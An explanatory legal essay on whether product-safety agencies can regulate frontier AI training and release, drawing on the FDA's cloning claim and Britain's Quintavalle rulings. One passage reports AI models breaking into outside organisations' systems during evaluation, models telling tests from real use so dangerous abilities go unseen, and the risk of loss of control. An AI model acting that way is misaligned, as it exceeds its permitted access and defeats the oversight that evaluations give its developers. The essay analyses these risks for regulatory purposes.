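# Can Product-Safety Agencies Regulate the Training and Release of Frontier AI Models?

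## Product-safety powers and the stages of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build these models, and most people encounter them as chatbots, coding assistants or agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In the United States, product-safety agencies include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates toys, heaters and other household goods. Congress passed their main statutes in 1938 and 1972, long before frontier models existed. Whether such agencies can lawfully control the training and release of frontier models depends on how their statutes are worded and when in a model's life they start to apply.

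### Four questions about any agency's power

An agency has no general licence to prevent harm. A legislature creates it by statute, and it holds the powers that the statute confers and no others. Officials may be certain that a machine is dangerous, and right, and still have no lawful way to stop it. Lawyers call an agency's legal power over a given thing, act or person its jurisdiction. Four questions settle how far a product-safety agency's power goes:

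- What thing does the power cover? The CPSC has power over a "consumer product", the FDA over drugs, medical devices and several other listed categories. Anything outside the category is somebody else's business, or nobody's.
- What act triggers the power? It may be a sale, an import or a clinical trial. Until someone performs that act, the agency usually has to wait.
- Which harms count? A statute about physical injury may give an agency no grip on fraud, lost jobs or stolen data.
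- What may the agency order? The power to make a company refund its customers does not carry with it a power to close the company's laboratory.

A claim of authority has to satisfy all four. An agency might show that an AI model is a product and that it is dangerous, but still have only statutory remedies designed for household goods such as kettles.

### The forms of product-safety power

Premarket approval is the strongest form. Under the drug provisions of the U.S. Code, a company may not "introduce or deliver for introduction into interstate commerce" a new headache tablet until the FDA has approved an application for it. The application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and works, along with its ingredients, composition, and the methods and controls used to make it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that examined proposals for an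 "FDA for AI", describes this as gatekeeping, in which the manufacturer must prove the drug is safe and the FDA has the most leverage before the drug goes on sale and much less afterwards.

Smith recounts in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that before 1938 a company could put a new drug on the market without consulting any federal agency. The 1906 statute covered adulterated and misbranded drugs, and only once they were in distribution. Congress had to pass another law to require a check before drugs went on sale.

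Under mandatory standards, by contrast, no official approves the individual product. In 2008, for example, Congress turned ASTM F963, a voluntary industry standard for toys, into binding law. According to the CPSC's *Toy Safety* page, a loose magnet small enough for a child to swallow must have a flux index (a measure of magnetic strength) below 50, and a pompom that comes off in testing must not fit through a hole 1.75 inches wide. Before a toy for children of 12 or under goes on sale, an outside laboratory tests it and the manufacturer or importer certifies that it complies. The CPSC accepts tests from more than 600 laboratories, according to its *Third Party Testing* page. This system depends on people knowing what to measure, and for frontier models they often do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation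 gap," in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

Reporting duties and recalls apply once goods are in people's homes. If a manufacturer learns that the handle of its kettle can snap when the kettle is full, it must tell the CPSC within 24 hours, even if nobody has been burned. If it is truly unsure whether the information is reportable, it normally has no more than ten working days to investigate. Many reports lead to no corrective action. If the Commission does find a substantial hazard, it may, after offering a hearing, order the company to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair or replace the kettles or refund buyers. It may also forbid the company to keep manufacturing them for sale. Under the recall section of the U.S. Code, both the reporting duty and these orders apply to products "distributed in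 commerce". The CPSC relies heavily on companies' reports because it is small. A law-firm overview published by Mondaq puts its last full appropriation, for fiscal year 2024, at about $151 million, and its request for 2026 covered 459 full-time staff.

The CPSC can seek a court injunction in an emergency, such as when a company refuses to withdraw an extension lead that can electrocute its user. It must sue in a federal district court and show an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The judge may then grant whatever temporary or permanent relief is necessary to protect the public, or order the seizure of the goods. The imminent-hazard section of the U.S. Code does not repeat the phrase "distributed in commerce", so it is the CPSC power most likely to apply before a product is sold. Even so, the target must be a consumer product, and the remedies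 Congress listed there (notice to purchasers, recall, repair, replacement, refund) are for products that somebody has already bought.

The CPSC's 1972 statute allowed it to set procedures under which manufacturers would notify it of new consumer products before distributing them. Congress repealed that section in 1981.

### The stages of a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight, or parameter. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. Developers do not program the model's abilities by hand. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

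Developers begin with pre-training. The model makes predictions about an enormous body of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when those predictions are wrong. The result is a model, stored as a large file of numbers, that is good at continuing whatever input it receives.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets tasks, scores the model's attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where the tasks call for tools, the model is already running code, browsing or operating a computer during training, usually in an environment that the developer means to keep sealed. Recent capability gains have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

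Before outsiders see the model, the developer's staff test it for dangerous abilities and often put it to work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. An internal system may have permission to read proprietary code, change experimental code, or even launch new training runs. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will first be deployed inside the companies that build them. The stages also overlap here, because a developer can keep fine-tuning an internal model without declaring a new version.

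A developer can release a model in two ways. It can offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on computers it controls or rents while customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then monitor use, change the model quickly or switch it off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. Anyone can then copy them, run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

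### Where each power begins

The table shows how the forms of power apply to these stages. It assumes that a frontier model is the kind of product these powers cover, an assumption a court might well reject.

| Stage | Power that would normally begin here | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | The developer has sold and shipped nothing |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | None | The same, although the model already acts |
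| Internal evaluation and deployment | None under most product law; under drug law, control of trials in people | Use by the maker's own staff is not a sale |
| Release by hosted service | Approval and certification, due just before; reporting duties, recalls and most injunctions after | The product reaches the public |
| Release of weights | The same powers | An order can stop further distribution by the developer but cannot retrieve copies |

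There are decent reasons for product-safety powers to start at sale. An unsold product cannot injure customers. Sales are also visible, and they give an agency a definite moment to act and a seller to hold responsible. The American statutes have a constitutional reason as well, since Congress legislates here under its power over interstate commerce. The list of prohibited acts in the food and drug chapter of the U.S. Code opens with introducing, adulterating and receiving goods in that commerce. The timing is also about right for many of the harms that people fear from AI, because outsiders cannot use a model to write malicious code or get advice on a pathogen until they, or someone they work with, have access to it.

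Other feared harms could occur before a model reaches any customer. Kwon and Casper argue that rules for frontier AI have inherited assumptions from product markets: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties attach at market entry. A model with access to its developer's own systems fits none of these assumptions well. An employee could use it for a harmful purpose, or it could act in ways that nobody intended. Users, journalists and outside researchers often spot problems in released products, but they would not see these. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in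 relevant areas. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before deployment. Harm before sale became real in the 2026 incidents, when models under evaluation broke into outside organisations' systems.

Drug law is the partial exception, and advocates of earlier AI oversight often cite it. A company must have an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect with the FDA before it tests an unapproved drug in people, and it submits trial protocols and results before and during the testing. The requirement applies to human trials, so a chemist may synthesise the compound without an IND. It is not obvious what the equivalent of a first human dose would be for a model that only its developers use but that could harm outsiders. The AI Now Institute points to another mismatch at the approval stage, because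 the FDA judges a drug against a particular use, while the full range of uses of a general-purpose model is unknown when it goes on sale.

When an agency's powers begin depends partly on how the statute is drafted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some expressly included internal use. A legislature can write a new statute with an earlier trigger, but an agency working under an older statute is bound by the trigger already in it.

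### How an American court reviews a claim of authority

When an agency claims power over something new, the developer can ask a court whether the statute allows it. For forty years, agencies had an advantage in such disputes because the 1984 *Chevron* decision required courts to accept an agency's permissible reading of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had required herring boat owners to pay for onboard observers, at up to $710 a day, under a statute that did not clearly say who should pay. The majority held that judges must use their independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute and cannot accept another merely because it is plausible: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." The majority considered deference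 least appropriate where the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power, and a product-safety agency would rely on that kind of ambiguity to reach AI training.

Courts still give agencies' judgments considerable weight, however. A court may find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has held to it since. An agency that first interpreted a 1972 statute to cover AI in 2026 would meet neither condition. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable", and courts must then respect the delegation and enforce its limits. Review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices remains deferential, so a judge would give the CPSC some latitude on whether a particular product is dangerous, but none on whether a model is a "consumer product". Rulings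 from the *Chevron* years that upheld specific agency actions also still stand as precedent. A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

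## The FDA's claim over human cloning

In January 1998 the FDA announced that nobody in the United States could clone a human being without its permission. No statute it administered mentioned cloning, and Congress had given it no new power. The agency relied on its existing authority over drugs and biological products (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines). It made the claim in a radio interview, several letters and testimony to Congress. No court has ruled on whether it had that authority. The episode bears on frontier AI because the FDA was using an old product-safety law to stop a new technology before anyone had used it.

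### From Dolly to the letters

In February 1997 the public learned that researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They used somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or a sperm, and it carries a full set of chromosomes. The researchers removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, placed a cell grown from an adult's mammary tissue beside the egg, and fused the two with an electrical pulse. After the fused cell had divided several times, they put the embryo into the womb of another sheep. Dolly was a genetic twin of the adult that had supplied the cell. Zoon (2001), who directed the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, told Congress that the researchers had failed 276 times before producing Dolly.

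President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning in March 1997 and asked private researchers to hold off. In June the National Bioethics Advisory Commission called human cloning "morally unacceptable" and recommended that Congress ban it. Congress had not done so by early 1998, when a physicist named Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being with private money, which the funding ban did not cover. He hoped to raise $2 million for a for-profit clinic serving infertile couples. Donna Shalala, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, called him a "mad scientist" and vowed to stop him, but it was unclear what law she could use.

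On 12 January Michael Friedman, the FDA's acting commissioner, told a Washington radio host that cloning a person without the agency's permission would be "a matter of breaking the law." The next day the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, wrote to Shalala that the FDA already had the power it needed. By 20 January newspapers were reporting Friedman's claim. *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* (Price, 1998), the first detailed critique, presents the claim as the agency agreeing with the trade association. But Friedman had taken the position before the association wrote, in the radio interview that Javitt and Hudson describe in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*.

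Senate Democrats soon used the FDA's claim against a Republican bill. The bill would have banned human nuclear transfer, even in the laboratory, and Republicans were trying to rush it through. Scientific and patient groups feared that it would end promising stem cell research. On 10 February Sharon Smith Holston, an FDA deputy commissioner, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the agency had jurisdiction and that nobody could proceed without an IND. She added that this authority did not settle "the larger question" of whether the country should prohibit cloning. Kennedy and two other Democrats cited the FDA's position on the Senate floor as a reason not to hurry, and the Democrats blocked the bill with a filibuster.

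The FDA may have had doubts about its claim. In *Borrowing Trouble*, Carmody (2000) quotes a July 1998 newspaper report that the agency was not comfortable with its position and had set up a working group. On 26 October, the FDA nevertheless sent its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998), usually called the "Dear Colleague" letter, to institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. The agency claimed jurisdiction over "clinical research using cloning technology to create a human being" under the Public Health Service Act and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but did not explain how either statute applied.

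The FDA repeated the claim in March 2001, after new announcements from would-be cloners. On 23 March Zoon wrote to Brigitte Boisselier, the scientific director of a religious group that said it would clone a dead child, and to Panos Zavos, a Kentucky scientist who also had cloning plans. Both letters mentioned possible enforcement action. Five days later, Zoon asked professional bodies to pass the warning on to their members, in the FDA's *Letter to Associations* (2001), and testified before a House subcommittee the same day.

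### The argument for an IND

In her testimony, Zoon traced the agency's authority to a 1993 notice about cell therapy. In it, the FDA said it would treat human cells as biological products, and also as drugs, if somebody had "propagated, expanded, selected, pharmacologically treated, or otherwise altered" them outside the body to administer them to people. Anyone who wanted to test such cells in patients needed an IND. The agency regarded nuclear transfer as another way of altering cells. On its web page *Use of Cloning Technology to Clone a Human Being*, it maintained that the technique was not reproduction, since no sperm was involved, and compared it to the technology for growing cartilage cells for knees. Javitt and Hudson, who were otherwise trying to help the agency, found this puzzling and asked what a cloned child is if not a product of reproduction.

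The testimony still left out several steps in the FDA's argument. Weiss (2001) reports them, drawing on Zoon and the FDA, in *Legal Barriers to Human Cloning May Not Hold Up*, a Washington Post article. Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act defines a biological product with a list that includes viruses, serums, toxins, vaccines and blood and ends with "analogous product." The product must be applicable to "the prevention, treatment, or cure of a disease or condition of human beings." Zoon argued that a cloned embryo was such a product and that it treated a condition, most notably infertility. The agency avoided the word "embryo" and used "somatic cell clone" instead.

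The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the FDA a second basis for its claim. The Act's definition of a drug covers articles for treating disease, but it also covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body," whether or not anyone is ill. According to the FDA, a cloned embryo affects a woman's body by making her pregnant. Zoon also cited the Act's provisions on medical devices but did not identify anything in the cloning process as a device.

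If the embryo was a drug, it was certainly a new drug, and nobody may distribute a new drug without FDA approval. Section 505(i) of the Act allows the agency to exempt clinical research from that prohibition, and researchers obtain the exemption through an IND. After filing, the researcher must wait at least 30 days, during which the FDA can impose a "clinical hold" if the study would expose human subjects to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The FDA had already announced that it would not let any human cloning study go ahead until the safety questions were resolved, so requiring an IND amounted to a ban. Anyone who ignored the requirement risked criminal prosecution. According to Price, a violation of the biologics provisions could bring up to a year in prison, and the civil penalty for a biological product that posed an imminent or substantial hazard reached $100,000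 a day.

The trade association had instead relied on the FDA's February 1997 proposal to regulate cells and tissues in tiers. The proposal would require premarket approval for those that were extensively manipulated, combined with non-tissue components or used for something other than their normal function. The association argued that replacing an egg's DNA with another person's was "much more than minimal manipulation." Price replied convincingly that the tiers determine only how strictly the FDA regulates something that already meets a statutory definition, so no amount of manipulation can turn a thing outside the statute into a product. The tiers were also only a proposal in 1998.

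The FDA claimed authority only over clinical research meant to create a human being. A scientist who makes a cloned embryo in a dish and takes stem cells from it has not administered anything to anyone, and Weiss reported that the FDA had no regulatory objection to that kind of work. The transfer of an embryo into a woman's womb triggered the agency's authority, and all the laboratory work that made the transfer possible could go on without its permission. An equivalent power over AI would begin when a developer first tried a model on people, and would not cover pre-training.

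Price suggested a constitutional reason for the same limit. In a 1982 case about self-hypnosis tapes sold as a remedy for insomnia and acne, a federal district court held that the tapes were medical devices but that the ideas recorded on them were not. She thought a court might likewise read the drug and device laws to cover applied research that could hurt someone but not pure research, and so avoid a conflict with the First Amendment.

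### Is a cloned embryo an article?

The drug and device definitions both cover "articles," and Price's main objection was that cloning does not involve one. The only possible article she could see was the embryo, but in ordinary English an article is a piece of goods. If a cloned embryo were an article, every embryo would be one, including those from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and from sex, and all of them affect a woman's body by making her pregnant. The FDA would then have the power to approve or forbid all human conception, which no one believes Congress intended in 1938.

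Price also pointed out that the FDA had never claimed that IVF embryos were drugs. When Congress held hearings on fertility clinics in the late 1980s, nobody suggested that the agency already had authority over them. The law Congress passed in 1992 gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Price further observed that the biological products listed in section 351 are components of living things, whereas an embryo is a complete organism. Representative Billy Tauzin was blunter, in a remark quoted in BioCentury's *Congress considering cloning legislation*: "I frankly do not find it obvious that a human fetus is a drug."

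The FDA's record on organ transplants also made its claim awkward. In 1983, as Carmody recounts, the agency told Congress that it had no authority over them. It conceded that one could argue that a transplanted organ was a drug, since an organ affects the structure and function of the body, but thought that this stretched the term beyond its traditional medical meaning. A cloned embryo seems at least as far from that meaning as a kidney. The FDA's best reply is that surgeons transplant a kidney largely unaltered, while cloning requires rebuilding a cell in a laboratory. Richard Merrill, a former FDA chief counsel, gave this reply some support in testimony transcribed in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2003). He doubted anyone still disputed that something found in the human body could be a drug if it was then manipulated or adapted for therapeutic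 use.

Javitt and Hudson offered a better answer to Price than the FDA ever did. They proposed that the article was the nucleus that the scientist inserts, and that the embryo need not be an article. In gene therapy, doctors transfer a piece of DNA into a patient's cells, often inside a modified virus, and the FDA already regulated both the DNA and the virus. By September 2000 it was overseeing more than 200 active gene-therapy INDs. Cloning transfers an entire genome, so on this view it is an extreme form of gene therapy. Under this argument, a pregnancy is not automatically a drug. The FDA would still need a way to exclude IVF, because some clinics inject a sperm into the egg, and sperm also carry DNA. It found a suitable formula in July 2001, when it claimed jurisdiction over therapies that transfer genetic material "by means other than the union of gamete nuclei" (gametes are eggs and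 sperm). This distinction is not in the statute, but it reflects a real biological difference.

A drug must affect somebody's body, but in cloning the nucleus goes into an egg in a dish. Javitt and Hudson replied that the relevant body was that of the future child, and they looked for precedents in which the FDA had protected people not yet born. The most famous is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects when women took it early in pregnancy. By the time Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, it had affected an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 babies, mostly abroad because the FDA had not approved it. No one suggested that it was unsafe for the women themselves. Javitt and Hudson also pointed to a 1979 rule that drug labels must describe risks to the fetus, and to the agency's review of IVF instruments for possible damage to embryos.

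These precedents show that harm to a future child can count when the FDA judges a product's safety, but they do less to show that cloning involves a product at all. Thalidomide was already a drug, taken by a living patient, and the IVF instruments were already devices. Merrill thought Congress probably had an existing person's body in mind when it wrote the definition, and he noted that the FDA had never made clear whether the recipient of the supposed drug was the mother or the clone. Javitt and Hudson themselves admitted that past practice did not prove the agency's legal power.

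The FDA's position on disease was stronger than Price allowed. She relied on a 1975 district court decision about pregnancy-test kits, which held that pregnancy is not a disease, and argued that cloning creates a pregnancy rather than treating one. But the FDA's theory treated infertility as the disease, which her article does not consider. She also worked from the 1994 text of section 351, which referred to "diseases or injuries." The 2000 version, quoted by Javitt and Hudson, has "disease or condition," and infertility is easier to fit under that wording. Critics quoted by Weiss still saw a gap, because a fertile person who wanted a clone out of vanity would have no condition to treat. To cover that case, the FDA would have to rely on the structure-or-function definition, which requires no illness.

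The device theory was the weakest. Price allowed that an embryo might count as an "implant," which appears in the device definition. However, the structure-or-function part of that definition excludes anything that achieves its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, and an embryo develops through these processes.

### State lines and the practice of medicine

The FDA's authority depends on a drug entering interstate commerce. A clinic that took an egg and a skin cell from its own patients and did all the cloning in one building could argue that no drug had done so. Merrill told the President's Council on Bioethics that the link to interstate commerce "might not be much of a linkage" but that there had to be one. The Act would apply even without a sale, for example if a university researcher sent an unapproved drug to a colleague in another state and neither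 intended to market it.

The clinic could also argue that it was practising medicine. The FDA accepts that it has no authority over how doctors practise, and opponents of its claim argued that food and drug law gave the agency no basis for stopping a doctor from trying to clone someone. IVF was again the comparison, since clinics performed it without anyone seeking drug approval for the embryos.

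Merrill suggested a practical reason for treating cloning differently from IVF. If the FDA declared that fertility clinics were dispensing drugs, all of those drugs would be unapproved, and the clinics would have to close at once. The agency had faced the same problem about 25 years earlier with intrauterine contraceptives, when it explained that calling them drugs would make every one on the market unlawful. With cloning there was no existing practice to disrupt. This explains the FDA's restraint over IVF, but a court would still want to know why the same statutory words covered one kind of embryo and not the other. An agency that tried to apply a premarket-approval statute to frontier models would cause far more disruption, since millions of people already use them.

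Two later rulings strengthened the FDA's position on interstate commerce and medical practice. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a Colorado clinic that took stem cells from patients, grew them in a laboratory, mixed them with an antibiotic and injected them into the same patients' injured joints. The clinic argued that this was simply medical practice. The court held that the mixture was both a drug and a biological product, and that doctors who make and administer a drug are not exempt from drug law. It also found a sufficient link to interstate commerce because the antibiotic had come from another state, even though the cells had stayed in Colorado.

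In *United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center* (2024), the appeals court for the western states reached a similar result. The clinics used enzymes to separate a mixture of cells from a patient's fat and then injected the mixture back into the patient. The appeals court reversed the trial judge, who had ruled for the clinics. It held that the mixture was a drug and that an FDA exception for tissue returned during the same surgical procedure did not cover it.

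After these decisions, a cloning clinic would probably lose an argument based on interstate commerce, since it would almost certainly buy culture fluids or chemicals from another state. It would also have trouble with the medical-practice argument. But in both cases the clinics injected cells into living patients to treat their conditions, so neither court had reason to decide whether an embryo or its nucleus is an article, or whether a drug can act on the body of someone who does not yet exist. Those were the hardest parts of the FDA's claim, and they are as uncertain now as they were in 1998.

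### Regulation by letter

An agency that claims a new power normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, explains its legal reasoning and invites comments. The FDA did none of this for human cloning. Merrill thought this unwise, partly because commenters often notice problems the agency has missed. Skipping these steps also weakened the FDA's chances in court. *Chevron* deference was still good law at the time, but in 2001 the Supreme Court had confined it mainly to interpretations adopted through rulemaking or formal adjudication. Javitt and Hudson went further and warned that a court might strike down the claim on procedural grounds alone, because courts had set aside agency actions that bound the public without notice and comment.

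The FDA could answer that it had not made a new rule. It described the 1998 letter as confirming its jurisdiction and the 2001 letter as a reminder. It had invited and answered comments on its 1993 notice about cell and gene therapy, and it viewed cloning as another case under the same policy. This is a respectable argument, but it depends on classing cloned embryos with cartilage cells and gene therapies, which the critics refused to do. Commenters in 1993 had no reason to raise this objection because Dolly, the cloned sheep, had not yet been born.

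*Loper Bright* has since made the dispute over *Chevron* deference moot, but the informality of the FDA's letters would still hurt its case. Courts give more weight to an agency's interpretation when it is thorough, and the letters contained almost no reasoning. Merrill refused to predict the outcome of a lawsuit because the agency had not yet put forward its best case. Applying the Act to cloning was "something of a stretch," he told the President's Council on Bioethics, "but maybe not an illegitimate stretch."

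### Why the claim went untested

The people with the strongest reason to sue the FDA were in a weak position to do so. Boisselier said in 2001 that she was tempted to challenge the agency, but Javitt and Hudson cite a news report that she was reluctant to go to court. Zavos did his work on human embryos outside the United States, where the FDA had no power over him. Neither had a working technique to defend, and when Javitt and Hudson wrote, there was no documented birth of a human clone.

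The mainstream organisations, which had lawyers and money, sided with the FDA. The president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which had nearly 1,000 member companies, said the agency had "clear and far-reaching authority" over attempts to clone human beings. The president of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, agreed and told Congress that no new legislation was necessary. Lars Noah, a food and drug law professor quoted by Weiss, attributed this support to researchers expecting more reasonable treatment from the FDA than from Congress. A congressional ban might have stopped their own research on cloned cells, whereas the FDA's claim stopped only the cloning of human beings, which almost none of them wanted to pursue. AI developers would have different incentives. If an agency blocked a finished frontier model, the company would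 have strong reason to sue and could easily afford to.

The letters also reached the review boards whose approval a university scientist needs to run a human trial. After October 1998, the boards had a written warning that a human cloning trial would be illegal without an IND. A scientist who thought the FDA was wrong would have had to risk prosecution to prove it. In a 2001 article that Javitt and Hudson cite, Merrill and his co-author Bryan Rose noted the claim's *in terrorem* effect, meaning that it worked as a threat by frightening people.

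It is hard to tell how much the FDA's threat did to prevent human cloning, because cloning was also biologically difficult. Ooplasm transfer provides better evidence, since the technique already existed and patients wanted it. In this fertility treatment, doctors inject material from a healthy donor's egg into the egg of a woman who has had trouble conceiving. The material includes mitochondria, which carry a few genes of their own, so the child has DNA from three people. By 2001 researchers had reported 15 healthy babies. In July of that year the FDA wrote to the researchers that the procedure required an IND, using much the same theory as it had for cloning. According to Javitt and Hudson, this effectively halted the treatment.

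The FDA had based its case entirely on safety, which left open whether safety was a proxy for moral objections and meant that the ban could be temporary. According to Merrill, Zoon told Congress that she would not withhold approval from a project that raised no questions of safety or effectiveness. Many members of Congress wanted a permanent ban, but they could not agree whether it should cover embryos made for research. The bills pending in 2002 died with that Congress, as BioWorld reported, and the House defeated another in 2007 by 213 votes to 204. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a member introduced another in 2013. By then, the FDA had been relying on its untested letter for 15 years. British judges, by contrast, had to decide in 2001 whether their statute covered cloned embryos.

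## The British ruling on cloned embryos

Britain already had a regulator for human embryos when Dolly was born. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). British lawyers therefore did not have to argue, as the FDA did, that an embryo was a drug. But the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. Between November 2001 and March 2003, three courts ruled in turn on whether the Act covered cloned embryos. The first held that it did not, and the other two held that it did.

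The 1990 Act applies at a much earlier stage than the law the FDA relied on. A scientist needed a licence to make an embryo in a dish, even if nobody planned to put it in a woman, so the HFEA controlled laboratory work that the FDA did not. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train a model. Licensed researchers could work on embryos for up to 14 days, and only for listed purposes. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the Act listed five purposes, and regulations added three in January 2001 to allow research towards treatments. The HFEA could attach conditions to a licence and could consider harms other than physical injury.

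### The High Court and the emergency Act

The challenge came from the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group opposed to embryo research, and its director, Bruno Quintavalle. The government wanted to let scientists clone embryos for medical research under HFEA licences. The Alliance argued that the HFEA could not license this work because a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act. This was an odd position for the group, since winning would leave cloned embryos with no protection. But a win would also remove the government's legal basis for approving the research and put pressure on Parliament to debate cloning afresh.

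On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance because the Act's definition of an embryo required fertilisation, which a cloned embryo had not undergone. Eleven days later, the government told the House of Lords that the judge had acknowledged its "powerful case" but had preferred the Act's literal words to its overall purpose. It said that, as the law stood, anyone could clone a human embryo and use it for research or to try to produce a baby, without regulation under the Act (Hansard 2001).

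Ministers planned to appeal but did not wait for the result. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. It made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". This wording covers every method except fertilisation, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The Department of Health's explanatory notes to the Act present it as fulfilling an existing government commitment to ban reproductive cloning by statute. The Act did not restrict research, so a British laboratory could still clone embryos without a licence, provided nobody put them in a woman.

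### The Court of Appeal

On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling. The judges read extra words into the definition, so that an embryo required complete fertilisation only "if it is produced by fertilisation". This condition did not apply to cloned embryos, so the definition covered them. A minister's written answer in Hansard (2002) confirmed that the HFEA again regulated their creation and use.

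*Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* describes three gaps that this repair left elsewhere in the Act. One concerned the rule that a licence cannot authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's axis) appears. The Act sets a deadline of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm, but cloning doesn't involve mixing them, so the count never starts. Lord Phillips, who headed the court, thought the gaps either had no practical significance or could be closed by the HFEA through licence conditions.

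The court justified reading in the words partly by citing the Human Rights Act 1998. Dyer's *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* reports the judges as saying that, since that Act, courts could "strain" a statute's language where necessary to achieve Parliament's purpose. The Act is a surprising authority for this, because it requires courts to read statutes compatibly with human rights, and the definition of an embryo did not depend on anyone's rights. Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* reports that Lord Phillips also said Parliament would certainly have included cloning in 1990 if it had known of the technique. He was probably right, but British judges are not supposed to decide cases on that ground. Quintavalle complained that the court had "usurped the functions of Parliament" and took the case to the House of Lords, whose judges, the Law Lords,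 were then the highest court for English cases.

### Lord Wilberforce's test

The Law Lords used a test from an earlier House of Lords case about abortion, *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981). The Abortion Act 1967 gave a defence against prosecution when a pregnancy was "terminated by a registered medical practitioner". In 1967, doctors performed abortions surgically. A new method, first reported in 1971, used the drug prostaglandin to cause contractions that expelled the fetus. A doctor inserted the catheter, but a nurse following the doctor's instructions could start the pump and adjust the flow for up to 30 hours. The doctor was on call but might never return. The nurses wanted to know whether they were committing a crime.

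Lord Wilberforce explained how a court should apply an old statute to new facts. The court starts with the situation Parliament knew about when it passed the Act, and assumes that Parliament aimed its policy at that situation. It may extend the Act to something new if that belongs to "the same genus of facts", or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. Judges should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament meant to be restrictive, and much less willing where the new subject is "different in kind or dimension" from the old one. They may never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known the new facts.

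He then refused to extend the Abortion Act, calling the government's proposed reading "rewriting" rather than "construction". Opinions on abortion differed strongly, so he thought the courts should allow only what Parliament had authorised on a fair reading. He said the nurses' larger role was a "new dimension" for Parliament to consider.

But Lord Wilberforce was in the minority, and the House held by three votes to two that the method was lawful. Lord Diplock, in the majority, said the Act was meant both to broaden the grounds for lawful abortion and to ensure that it was done skilfully and hygienically. He reasoned that because Parliament had required the treatment normally to take place in a hospital or another approved place, it must have expected a team to carry it out, with nurses doing their ordinary work and a doctor in charge throughout. The test that later judges adopted comes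 from a dissent, although Lord Diplock's attention to purpose is compatible with it.

### The test applied to cloned embryos

On 13 March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, all five Law Lords ruled for the government. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, adopted Lord Wilberforce's test.

He began with the Act's purpose, which was to protect live human embryos created outside the body. In 1990 fertilisation was the only known way to create one, so the drafters had no reason to provide for any other. In his view, the words "where fertilisation is complete" specified when protection began and did not limit which embryos received it. Reading an Act in light of what Parliament was trying to achieve is called purposive interpretation. A literal reading would have defeated the Act's purpose. *Applying Laws Across Time*, a scholarly article on the case law,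 gives the example of someone placing a cloned human embryo inside an animal, which no provision would have prevented.

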